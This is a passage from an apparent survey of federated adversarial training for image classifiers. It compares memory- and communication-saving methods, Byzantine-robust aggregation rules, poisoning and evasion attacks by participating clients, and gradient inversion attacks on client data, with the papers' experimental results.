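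FedRBN saves computation but not memory, because ordinary training of a large network also needs a full backward pass. A device with too little memory can move parameters and intermediate results to and from storage during training, but this is slow. PGD makes it slower because every attack step goes through the whole network again.

FedProphet avoids memory swapping by cutting the network into consecutive modules and training them in order. Tang and colleagues cut VGG16, which needs 302 MB to train on CIFAR-10, into seven modules that each fit in 60 MB. For Caltech-256, they cut ResNet-34, which needs 1,130 MB, into modules of at most 224 MB.

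The first module receives the image. A temporary linear layer on top of the module predicts the class, so the module has its own loss. Once the module's accuracy stops improving, the clients freeze it and train the second module on its outputs, and so on to the end of the network.

For adversarial training, each module has to withstand changes to its own input. For the first module, these are changes of up to $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 in the image. They alter its output $z_1$ by some amount, and the second module has to withstand a change of that size in $z_1$. The whole network is robust if every module limits the change it passes on and the last one classifies correctly despite the change that reaches it.

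A module could do well with its temporary classifier and still pass on a large change, if the change lies in directions that the linear layer ignores. To discourage this, FedProphet adds $\frac{\mu}{2}\|z_m\|^2$ to the loss of module $m$. Tang and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex in $z_m$ with constant $\mu$, and an attack can't raise it by more than $c$, the output changes by at most

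$$\|\Delta z_m\| \le \frac{\|g\|}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{\|g\|^2}{\mu^2}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_m$. The added term alone gives a very loose limit. They used $\mu = 10^{-5}$, so even with $g = 0$ and $c = 0.1$ the bound is $\sqrt{0.2/10^{-5}} \approx 141$. In their experiments, values of $\mu$ up to $10^{-5}$ made little difference to robustness, and values of $10^{-4}$ or more could make training diverge. They explain the small effect by the classification loss itself, which already limits the change for most inputs.

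The server sets the size of the attack on each module. The clients measure how much the finished module's output changes under attack, and the server multiplies the average change by a factor that starts low, for example at 0.3. The server increases the factor by 0.1 if the ratio of clean to robust accuracy rises more than 5% above its value for the previous module, and reduces the factor if the ratio falls more than 5% below that value.

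A client with enough memory and speed trains the current module together with some of the later ones, as long as this takes no longer than the slowest client needs to train one module. The server averages each module over the clients that trained it.

The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, with strong label skew and simulated devices ranging from phone chips to graphics cards. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20. FedRolex is an older method in which each client trains a thinned-out copy of the network.

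| Method | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT, with swapping | 79.7 / 56.8 | 46.6 / 19.8 |
| FedRolex with adversarial training | 67.1 / 54.1 | 30.2 / 11.8 |
| FedRBN | 84.8 / 42.9 | 78.4 / 3.1 |
| FedProphet | 77.8 / 59.2 | 45.0 / 19.7 |
| FedProphet, one module per client | 71.7 / 57.2 | 14.7 / 7.9 |

FedProphet roughly matched plain federated adversarial training while using a fifth of the memory. It was about twice as fast on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 to 10.8 times as fast on Caltech-256.

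FedProphet depends heavily on its stronger clients. When every client trained one module at a time (last row), clean accuracy on Caltech-256 fell from 45.0% to 14.7%. Increasing the share of weak devices also reduced robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 19.7% to 14.9%. FedProphet would probably do much worse than in its main results if every device were weak.

When most clients lacked the resources for adversarial training and the data had label skew, FedRBN's accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.0% for plain FAT, and zero on Caltech-256. FedRBN is designed to address feature skew rather than label skew.

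The robust accuracies in this experiment are unusually high. The small network reached 54.3% under PGD-20, while a small network trained with plain FAT on IID data reached 42% in *CalFAT*. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the absolute accuracies.

### Learning from a robust teacher

A pretrained model can also reduce the clients' work, because they do not have to learn everything from their own data. *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* introduces PM-AFL++, in which every client holds a large, robust teacher model, trains a small network to imitate it, and sends only the small network. For CIFAR-10, this small network has 0.32 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million for the ResNet-18 that the competing methods used.

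The client also blends pairs of images to get more varied examples. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \|f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}) - f^{\text{glo}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term compares the small network's class probabilities with the teacher's on unaltered images and their blends. The second makes the same comparison, except that the small network receives PGD images while the teacher still receives the unaltered ones. The third is a pull towards the global model, much like DBFAT's. On CIFAR-10, this term added less than a percentage point to either accuracy.

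The saving in communication is large, but it comes mainly from using a small network, which plain FAT could also do. The saving also doesn't count sending the teacher to clients. The teacher for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34-10, has about 48 million parameters, as many as a client uploads in all 150 rounds of training. In the usual 32-bit format it takes up 193 MB, three times what FedProphet allows for training a module.

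The small network reduces computation, but the number of attack steps stays the same. The clients also need the teacher's predictions. They can compute these once for the original images and store them, but each new blend requires another pass through the teacher.

Two of the experiments help separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of network size. They cover networks of different sizes, trained with and without a teacher for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. The table shows clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

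| Network | Parameters sent | Plain FAT | PM-AFL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.3 million | 26.4 / 17.5 | 50.1 / 20.3 |
| ResNet-10 | 4.9 million | 33.3 / 19.2 | 58.0 / 24.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 28.8 / 17.2 | 57.2 / 25.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48.3 million | 27.9 / 16.4 | 55.9 / 24.8 |

With the small network, PM-AFL++ raised clean accuracy by 24 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only three. The gain in robustness was larger for ResNet-18, at 8.5 points.

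Given these gains, it is unclear why the clients should train at all. A teacher that assigns probabilities to the ten CIFAR-10 classes must already have learned them from labelled images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 87.5% clean and 53.4% AutoAttack accuracy. If the teacher is close to this average, it is far better than every model in the table, including the one with the same architecture. A client with room for the teacher could use it directly. PM-AFL++ makes more sense when the finished model must run on devices too small for the teacher. But a central organisation could then also train the small network from the teacher on public images, and the experiments do not include this alternative.

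On MNIST, the advantage was larger. PM-AFL++ reached 23.6% under AutoAttack, while the best competitor with the same small network reached 8.2%. On CIFAR-100, adversarial logit pairing without a teacher scored 22.2% under AutoAttack, and PM-AFL++ scored 22.1%. But the CIFAR-100 figures are hard to believe, because plain FAT with a small network scored 53.4% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and only 26.4% on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes.

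### FedAPT: tuning prompts for a frozen model

The clients can also keep a large pretrained model frozen and train a small addition to it. *FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to match pictures with text. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. The addition here is a prompt, a small set of trainable vectors that the client feeds into the model along with the text or the image.

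Label skew limits the attack here, as it does in CalFAT, because a client's adversarial examples only make the model mistake one of that client's classes for another. FedAPT is designed to give each client some information about its missing classes through a shared set of vectors called the beacon.

1. The server sends out the text prompt, a small network called the prompt generator, and the beacon.
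2. The generator combines the text prompt with the beacon to produce a visual prompt for the image side of CLIP.
3. The client runs three PGD steps against the whole model and updates the text prompt and the generator on the altered images.
4. It sends both back, along with its own version of the beacon, which it takes from its text embeddings.
5. The server averages the prompts and generators. It mixes 90% of the old beacon with 10% of the average of the new ones.

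If the generator's attention matrices are 512 × 512, it has about 0.9 million parameters, compared with roughly 150 million in all of CLIP. The upload is therefore small, but clients still need a lot of computation because each PGD step must backpropagate through the frozen image encoder to reach the pixels.

In the main experiment, Zhai and colleagues divided ImageNet's thousand classes among 100 clients, giving each client ten classes with eight images per class. They tested the result on ImageNet and, without further training, on 14 other datasets. They also compared FedAPT with five other ways of tuning prompts adversarially. Among those five, tuning visual prompts alone did best on average.

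| Test | Visual prompts alone | FedAPT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD-100 | 19.6% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, CW | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| Average of 15 datasets, PGD-100 | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Average of 15 datasets, CW | 6.9% | 16.9% |

All the methods relied on CLIP's pretraining, because the 100 clients had only 8,000 images between them, far too few to learn a thousand classes from scratch. FedAPT also correctly classified 71.4% of attacked images from Caltech101 without training on that dataset, so its ability to recognise those objects must come largely from CLIP. Pretraining doesn't explain FedAPT's lead, though, since all the methods started from the same CLIP model.

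The beacon accounts for only part of the lead. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD by an average of 1.8 points when FedAPT was trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 3.2 points when it was transferred from ImageNet to ten other datasets. The advantage seems related to label skew. It was 8.8 points with ten classes per client, fell to 0.7 points with 100, and disappeared when clients had access to all 1,000.

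The attacks in these tests were weak. The perturbation limit was 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the tests did not include AutoAttack. The much lower accuracy under CW suggests that the PGD results overstate robustness. With limits of 2/255 and 3/255, FedAPT kept its lead, but every method became less accurate.

### Lorica: a personal classifier on a shared model

The image encoder in these experiments was a vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. Ahmed Aldahdooh and colleagues studied federated adversarial training of vision transformers in 2022. They focused on the server's averaging, weighting each client by how similar its last layer was to the global model's. Later work has turned to training only a small part of the transformer.

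*Lorica* does this with LoRA-FA, a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The client keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + AB$. If $W$ is 768 × 768, it has 589,824 entries, while $A$ and $B$ have 6,144 each at rank 8. Standard LoRA trains both $A$ and $B$, but LoRA-FA trains only $B$.

The clients send their LoRA-FA parameters to the server and keep the final classification layer local. The shared part learns features that withstand attacks, while each client's classifier fits that client's mix of classes. The server's averaging rule is meant to limit the influence of Byzantine clients. In a second phase, each client selects some layers to adjust further for clean accuracy and freezes the others.

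A preliminary test without federation shows what LoRA-FA saves. The test used TRADES on CIFAR-10 and started from pretrained models. ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer, and ViT-L is a large one.

| Model and training | Parameters trained | Memory | Time per epoch | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full | 11.2 million | 1.25 GB | 380 s | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-18, LoRA-FA | 0.26 million | 0.49 GB | 300 s | 60.0% | 46.7% |
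| ViT-B, full | 84.8 million | 4.86 GB | 1,900 s | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| ViT-B, LoRA-FA | 1.04 million | 1.57 GB | 1,460 s | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| ViT-L, full | 292 million | 11.43 GB | 6,380 s | 70.7% | 62.2% |
| ViT-L, LoRA-FA | 1.15 million | 3.32 GB | 4,390 s | 75.9% | 63.0% |

For ViT-B, LoRA-FA trained 82 times fewer parameters and cut memory use by two-thirds, but it cut training time by only 23%. As with FedAPT, every attack step still has to go through the frozen layers. A pretrained model eases the limit on computation less than it eases the other two.

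LoRA-FA improved both the clean and robust accuracy of the transformers but lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy by nearly eight points, so it seems to depend on a strong pretrained model. All six models were pretrained, so the test doesn't measure how much pretraining itself contributes. The robust accuracies may also be too high, since they are only 5 to 13 points below clean accuracy, while the average gap in Bunzel's comparison, which used AutoAttack, is 34 points.

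For the complete method, *Lorica* reports up to 68 times less communication than competing methods, and improvements of up to 35.3% in robustness and 55.0% in clean accuracy. However, personal models have an easier task than a shared one. In the preliminary federated experiments, on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, each client's test images had the same class mix as its training images. If 90% of a client's images showed ships, its model could score 90% by always answering "ship", whereas a shared model would score only 10% that way on a balanced test set with ten classes.

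## Participants who attack the model

*Lorica* accounts for clients that sabotage training, whereas most methods for federated adversarial training assume that every client follows the procedure. A dishonest client can do harm in two ways. A Byzantine client sends the server false updates, which corrupt the shared model. Another client may train honestly and then use its copy of the model to make adversarial examples that fool the other participants' models. Screening updates can stop the first attack but not the second, because the second client's updates are genuine.

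### Filters for Byzantine clients

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear rule for combining updates, including averaging, tolerates even one Byzantine client. Suppose four of five equally weighted clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 for some parameter, and the fifth sends 9. The average is 2.76, larger than any honest value, and a more extreme value from the fifth client would move it further.

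Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that ignores outliers. The server has to assume a maximum number $f$ of Byzantine clients among the $n$ in the round.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps the update of a single client. It gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $V_i$, and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example with $f = 1$, each score covers the two nearest values. The value 1.1 wins with 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while 9 scores about 117.

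Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. One version finds the median of the clients' values and averages the $n - 2f$ values closest to it. In the example, the median is 1.2, and the three closest values (1.0, 1.1 and 1.2) average 1.1. Other versions drop a fixed share of the largest and smallest values.

Bulyan combines Krum with averaging of individual parameters. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server applies Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. The second step removes extreme values of single parameters that Krum may miss because it measures the distance between whole updates.

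This protection discards much of the honest clients' work. With 51 clients, Krum and trimmed mean tolerate up to 24 Byzantine clients. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives Bulyan's limit as $(n-3)/4$, which is 12 here. At these limits, Krum keeps one update out of 51, and the other two rules average three values for each parameter.

### What the attacks did to robustness

Zizzo and colleagues tested all three filters in their idealised setting with 51 clients, including as many malicious clients as each filter is designed to resist. Against trimmed mean and Bulyan, the malicious clients sent updates that were meant to stop the model from converging but stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, except for Krum under attack, where the robust accuracy comes from a better test than standard PGD.

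| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.1 / 90.9 | – | 88.7 / 69.4 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 99.0 / 92.8 | 94.0 / 46.2 | 85.1 / 69.1 | 70.0 / 50.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.1 / 92.7 | 96.6 / 79.0 | 88.9 / 70.0 | 78.1 / 60.1 |
| Krum | 97.4 / 81.8 | 88.4 / 0.3 | 85.5 / 70.0 | 77.3 / 4.2 |

On MNIST, the attack on trimmed mean lowered clean accuracy by only five points but cut robust accuracy from 92.82% to 46.20%, so a server that monitored only clean accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The 46.20% comes from the best round, after which robust accuracy quickly fell further.

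Bulyan kept 79.01% robust accuracy on MNIST, and Zizzo and colleagues concluded that it was the only filter to offer meaningful protection. But they tested Bulyan against 12 malicious clients and trimmed mean against 24, so the results do not show which would do better against the same number.

The attack on Krum instead aimed to make the server adopt a model that only seems robust. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it makes no progress when a model's gradients have almost vanished, even if a small change to the image would fool the model. This is called gradient masking. On MNIST, the manipulated model appeared to have a robust accuracy of 81.99% under standard PGD, about the same as a model trained with Krum by honest participants. When Zizzo and colleagues corrected for the masking, its robust accuracy was 0.29%. Its accuracy was 12.64% on adversarial examples made on a separate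 model, which do not depend on the target's gradients.

Trimmed mean and Bulyan resisted this attack because they combine values from several clients, which destroys the fine adjustments that masking requires. Krum instead uses a single client's update unchanged. It was also the only filter that clearly reduced robustness on MNIST when there was no attack, with a drop of nine points.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

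The filters' limits apply to the clients in a single round, and a large federation usually picks only a few clients at random. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, with five clients per round. Their median-based filter tolerates two malicious clients out of five. With 35% of all clients malicious, a random group of five contains three or more malicious clients about 23% of the time. Even if only 5% were malicious, this would happen about once in a thousand rounds, and one such round may be enough to replace the model.

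The proposed safeguard is certification, a calculation that proves that no permitted change to a given image can alter the model's answer. It tracks all permitted versions of the image through the network at once. The calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot make its result wrong, but it fails to certify many images that are safe.

On MNIST, an honestly trained model scored 92.0% under PGD and a tampered one 95.2%, so the tampered model would have looked better on the usual test. For changes of up to 0.1, certification guaranteed correct answers on 91.4% of images for the honest model and none for the tampered one. At 0.25, the limit used in training, it certified no images for either model. The server could still tell them apart by the certified loss, which measures how far a model is from passing. The loss was 33 for the honest model and about 44,000 for the tampered one.

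In the proposed system, the server accepts a round only if clean, PGD and certified accuracy are all at least 90% of their previous values and the certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round. The server needs labelled images for these checks, and a federation may not have any. The experiments set aside 5,000 images for measuring accuracy and another 1,000 (MNIST) or 100 (CIFAR-10) for certification.

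Zizzo and colleagues also considered attackers who know which images the server will certify. On MNIST, such attackers could pass the check when it covered few images. As the number grew, they had to make the model more robust to pass, and with 500 images they had not succeeded after 72 hours of computation. On CIFAR-10 they failed altogether. These were small networks, though, and certification can take several seconds even with fast methods. A server with a large model would have time to check only a few images, which favours the attacker.

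### Honest clients that look like attackers

In the example with five clients, trimmed mean dropped both the false value of 9 and the honest value of 1.5. With IID data, honest values differ mostly by chance, so dropping one does little harm. With non-IID data, the client that sent 1.5 may be the only one with many ship images, and if the server keeps dropping its values, the model will be poor at recognising ships.

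Krum's guarantees assume that honest updates lie close together, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that non-IID data violate this assumption. Bulyan has the same problem because it uses Krum to select updates. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) reports that filters that remove outliers one after another also reject legitimate updates from non-IID clients. According to *LEGATO* (2021), filters often reduce a model's performance even when nobody is attacking.

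A looser filter would keep more honest updates but also let through more false ones. Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that clients' models move further apart in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which makes it harder to choose how strict the filter should be. In a test for *Lorica* with 15 clients, the Byzantine client's update overlapped with those of honest clients with unusual data, so distance alone could not identify it.

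Uneven computing power among clients adds to the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 40 clients on CIFAR-10 in two setups. In the first, adversarial examples made up 40% of every client's data. In the second, only 15 clients produced adversarial examples, but the total number was about the same. Without any attack, robustness was 14% lower in the second setup with trimmed mean aggregation and 20% lower with median aggregation.

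A likely reason is that 25 of the 40 clients were training on unaltered images. With this majority, the median of each parameter would usually lie among their values, and the filter would discard much of what the other 15 had learned about adversarial examples. This is a serious obstacle for methods such as FedRBN, which save computation by having only a minority of clients train adversarially. The same paper shows that a small group of malicious clients can gradually remove a model's robustness while its clean accuracy stays high.

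*Robust Adversarial Defenses in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a journal study, examines this conflict more systematically for ordinary federated learning. Despite its title, it covers poisoning, in which malicious clients corrupt training, not altered test images. Li, Wu and colleagues developed ways to split data with measurable amounts of label and feature skew, then tested established defences against untargeted attacks, which aim to damage the model in general. Skewed data made the clients' models differ more, so the defences were less able to preserve accuracy while resisting the attack. Skew and attack together could also cause severe damage. Adversarial training probably makes this worse, but the researchers did not test it.

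The threat from Byzantine clients depends on the size of the federation. Xiong and colleagues object that research on poisoning often lets the attacker control 10% to 25% of all clients. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, 10% would be 100 million. They also cite a review which found that most poisoning and Byzantine attacks do much less damage than claimed in large federations, even without a defence. But in a federation of five hospitals, a single dishonest member is 20% of the clients. Bulyan could not protect such a group, since it needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker.

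### Attacks by clients that trained honestly

FedAvg gives every client the same final model, so a malicious client can compute its exact gradients and carry out a white-box attack, the kind PGD was designed for. The client can do this on its own device after training, which leaves the server and the other clients nothing to detect. For example, a spammer who helps train a federated spam filter can check in advance which messages will get through.

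Participants do not always have full access to the model. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, note that an app such as Google's Gboard keyboard can encrypt or encapsulate the model so that users help train it but cannot read it. Such a user still has some of the training data and can train a substitute model on it. Adversarial examples made with the substitute often transfer to the real model.

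Li, Gao and Wang divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with IID data and trained a federated ResNet-50 without adversarial training. A substitute model trained on five clients' data, about 2,500 images, produced adversarial examples that fooled the federated model about 70% of the time. With seven clients' data, the rate was about 80%. These rates cover only images that the federated model had classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the substitute. Hiding the model therefore gives little protection if it isn't robust.

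They also found that federated training makes transfer somewhat harder. Adversarial examples from a centrally trained ResNet-50 fooled another central model 91% of the time but a federated one only 72%. Transfer fell further as the data became more dispersed and more varied between clients, and averaging the clients' models also reduced it.

### Personalised models and pFedDef

If each client has a somewhat different model, an attacker inside the federation no longer knows the target model exactly. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much this protects clients. They compared attacks by participants, which they call internal evasion attacks, with external attacks by someone who has trained a separate model.

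Their defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM, an existing method for personalised federated learning. FedEM assumes that every client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions, three in these experiments. The clients train one shared model $h_m$ for each distribution, and client $c$ combines them with its own weights:

$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m(x)$$

One client might use weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In each round, a client estimates how likely each of its images is to have come from each distribution, and uses these estimates to update its weights and its copies of the three models. The server then averages the clients' copies of each model separately.

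Clients with spare computing power can make extra adversarial examples for those without. Suppose half of all training images should be adversarial, but one client lacks the computing power to make any. Another client with similar mixture weights then alters more than half of its own images, so that each of the three shared models still trains on about the intended share of adversarial images. This helped most when few clients had the resources for adversarial training.

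In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 40 clients with non-IID data trained for 150 rounds, and every client then attacked every other client with ten-step PGD. The attack limited the L2 norm of the change to each image, so the results are not comparable with those at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
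| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Plain FAT | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Each client alone, with adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |

Plain FAT almost completely resisted the outsider's attacks but was only 30% accurate against attacks from other participants. The outsider's model came from FedAvg, apparently without adversarial training, so its attacks were probably easy to resist. pFedDef raised accuracy against other participants to 48% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, it raised accuracy against other participants from 18% to 35% with no loss of clean accuracy.

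The 30% and the 48% measure different things because the attacker has the victim's exact model in plain FAT but only a similar one in pFedDef. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the attacker not having the victim's model, and it could disappear if that model leaked. The attacker is also missing little information, since every participant receives all three shared models and lacks only the victim's mixture weights. Kim and colleagues tested part of this risk by letting up to three clients with different data combine their attacks. This made attacks on FedEM more successful but not attacks on pFedDef.

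The set-up also favours pFedDef because the experimenters created the clients' data by mixing three distributions, exactly as FedEM assumes. A much simpler method, in which clients trained the finished plain FAT model a little longer on their own data, raised that model's robustness to internal attacks to about the same level, though clean accuracy eventually fell.

FedEM and pFedDef both work by making the clients' models different, whereas FedDynAT and SFAT try to limit this client drift. Drift is harmful when the server has to average the models into one, but it protects clients from each other when they keep separate models. Kim and colleagues measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie along the directions an attack would take. The average distance was zero for plain FAT, 4.5 for FedEM and 32.7 for pFedDef.

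This puts the defences against the two kinds of dishonest client in conflict, because Byzantine filters work best when honest updates are alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may not suit pFedDef, partly because the server averages three models instead of one. They also acknowledge that without a filter, a client could overwhelm the average with very large updates. Adversarial training gave some protection against cruder sabotage. When ten of the 40 clients trained on scrambled labels, clean accuracy fell noticeably with FedAvg and FedEM but much less with plain FAT and pFedDef.

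### Which clients can fool each other

Xiong and colleagues studied which clients are most vulnerable to attacks from one another. Their theorem suggests that adversarial examples transfer best between clients with similar class proportions. To test this, they trained models with FedProx on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using 10 or 100 clients. Each client kept its own local model, and the attacker used its own to make adversarial examples.

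The attacks succeeded less often when the parameters of the attacker's and victim's models were further apart. The difference in class proportions also mattered, but less consistently. Its rank correlation with the gap in loss between the two models was a little over 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Xiong and colleagues then added a filter for images to plain FAT. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image $x$ as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength given by a singular value in the matrix $\Sigma$. A trainable mask $M$ changes these strengths before the image enters the network:

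$$x = U \Sigma V^\top \quad \longrightarrow \quad U(\Sigma \odot M)V^\top$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The mask is supposed to weaken the patterns that attackers exploit and keep those that identify the object. Each client trains its mask together with its model, giving equal weight to unaltered and PGD images. Xiong and colleagues combine these models with an ordinary weighted average, which does not filter out Byzantine clients, although they call it "robust federated aggregation".

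The defence was tested with four attacks designed for gradient-based transfer, each with 100 steps and $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks. WRN28 is a large image classifier (WideResNet-28-10), and VGG11 is an older, simpler one.

| Data | VGG11, plain FAT | VGG11, with mask | WRN28, plain FAT | WRN28, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
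| CIFAR-10, IID | 93.5 / 78.0 | 92.6 / 79.9 | 86.0 / 78.2 | 86.4 / 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 86.1 / 45.1 | 83.6 / 49.9 | 74.5 / 45.7 | 77.5 / 54.1 |
| SVHN, IID | 95.7 / 42.9 | 95.7 / 45.6 | 95.7 / 54.9 | 95.5 / 56.5 |
| SVHN, non-IID | 93.6 / 27.4 | 94.1 / 28.5 | 90.8 / 23.2 | 92.0 / 25.0 |

Without adversarial training, accuracy under every attack was below 1%. The mask improved on plain FAT in all eight comparisons, but by less than two points in half of them. The largest gain, 8.4 points for WRN28 on non-IID CIFAR-10, is hard to interpret because WRN28 was much less accurate than VGG11 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A larger, newer network should normally do better, so WRN28's training may have been poorly tuned.

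The difference between IID and non-IID data is much larger than the effect of the mask. With both networks, plain FAT's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from about 78% with IID data to 45% with non-IID data. Adversarial training on non-IID data produced a weaker model, and this outweighed any protection against each other that clients gained from having different data. All of these attacks were transferred from another client's model. With plain FedAvg, all participants use the same model, so an attacker would not need transfer.

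## What stays private and what adversarial training reveals

Some attackers want to recover the clients' training data rather than damage or fool the model. The images stay on the client, but the client computes its update from them, so anyone who sees the update can try to reconstruct them. Adversarial training seems to make this easier.

### Three meanings of "private"

"Private" has three senses in papers on federated learning. Usually it means only that the data never leave the client. Every method described so far meets this standard, except those that pool some of the clients' images.

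Secure aggregation also hides each client's update from the server, which learns only the sum. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If one client's parameter is 0.3, the other's is 0.5 and the random number is 7.2, the first sends 0.3 + 7.2 = 7.5 and the second sends 0.5 − 7.2 = −6.7. The server can compute the sum, 0.8, but neither of the original values.

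Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any output can reveal about one record. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon_{\text{DP}}}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\epsilon_{\text{DP}}$ is unrelated to the limit $\varepsilon$ on adversarial changes. With a budget of 1.7, adding one patient's scan to the data can make any outcome at most $e^{1.7} \approx 5.5$ times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With a budget of 7, the factor is about 1,100, which is a very weak guarantee.

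The "record" can be a single image or everything one client holds. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025) recommends the second definition when a person contributes many examples, because protecting each one separately may not protect the person. Clients can add the noise before sending their updates (local differential privacy), or the server can add it after combining them (global). According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), the local form gives a stronger guarantee, while the global form reduces accuracy only slightly. The global form does not hide the original updates from the server.

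A simple case shows why keeping data on the client is not enough. Suppose a client trains on one image $x$, and a neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, the gradient is $gx$ for the weights and $g$ for the bias. Dividing one by the other gives $x$, as Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, explain. With $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ and $g = -0.5$, the weight gradients are $(-0.15, -0.10)$ and the bias gradient is $-0.5$, so the division returns $(0.3, 0.2)$. The server knows which parameters it sent out, so it can read these gradients off the client's reply. (The learning rate cancels in the division.)

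Secure aggregation would stop this server by giving it only the sum of the updates. But if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's. Secure aggregation also doesn't change the finished model, which may reveal whether a particular scan was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this kind of disclosure to a degree set by its privacy budget.

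### Reconstructing images from updates

Division no longer isolates an image when several images activate the same neuron. Most gradient inversion attacks therefore use a search. The attacker starts with random images $x$ and adjusts them until they would have produced the observed gradient:

$$\min_{x}\; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta L(x^*, y^*),\, \nabla_\theta L(x, y)\big) + \lambda\, \omega(x)$$

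Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the client's real images and labels, $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between gradients, and $\omega$ favours images that look natural, for instance by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The attacker often works out the labels $y$ first. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the first practical attack recovered batches of up to eight small images. A later one recovered up to 100 small images or a single large one.

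Larger batches make the search harder because the client sends only the average of the images' gradients. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error with a term proportional to the square root of the batch size times the number of values per image. Going from one image to 64 multiplies this term by eight. The proof assumes that the search problem is convex, which isn't true for real networks, but the error also grew with batch size in the experiments.

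Images of the same class are also harder to separate. Guo and colleagues measured success by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for a perfect copy. For batches of four CIFAR-10 images, SSIM was 0.74 when the images all had different classes and 0.41 when they all had the same class.

Local training also makes the attack harder, because the server receives only the total change after many steps. The attacker can simulate the whole local training run during the search, but this requires the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The table shows the SSIM that Guo and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-100 with batches of 16.

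| Local epochs | Attacker knows the settings | Attacker guesses the settings | Attacker assumes a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

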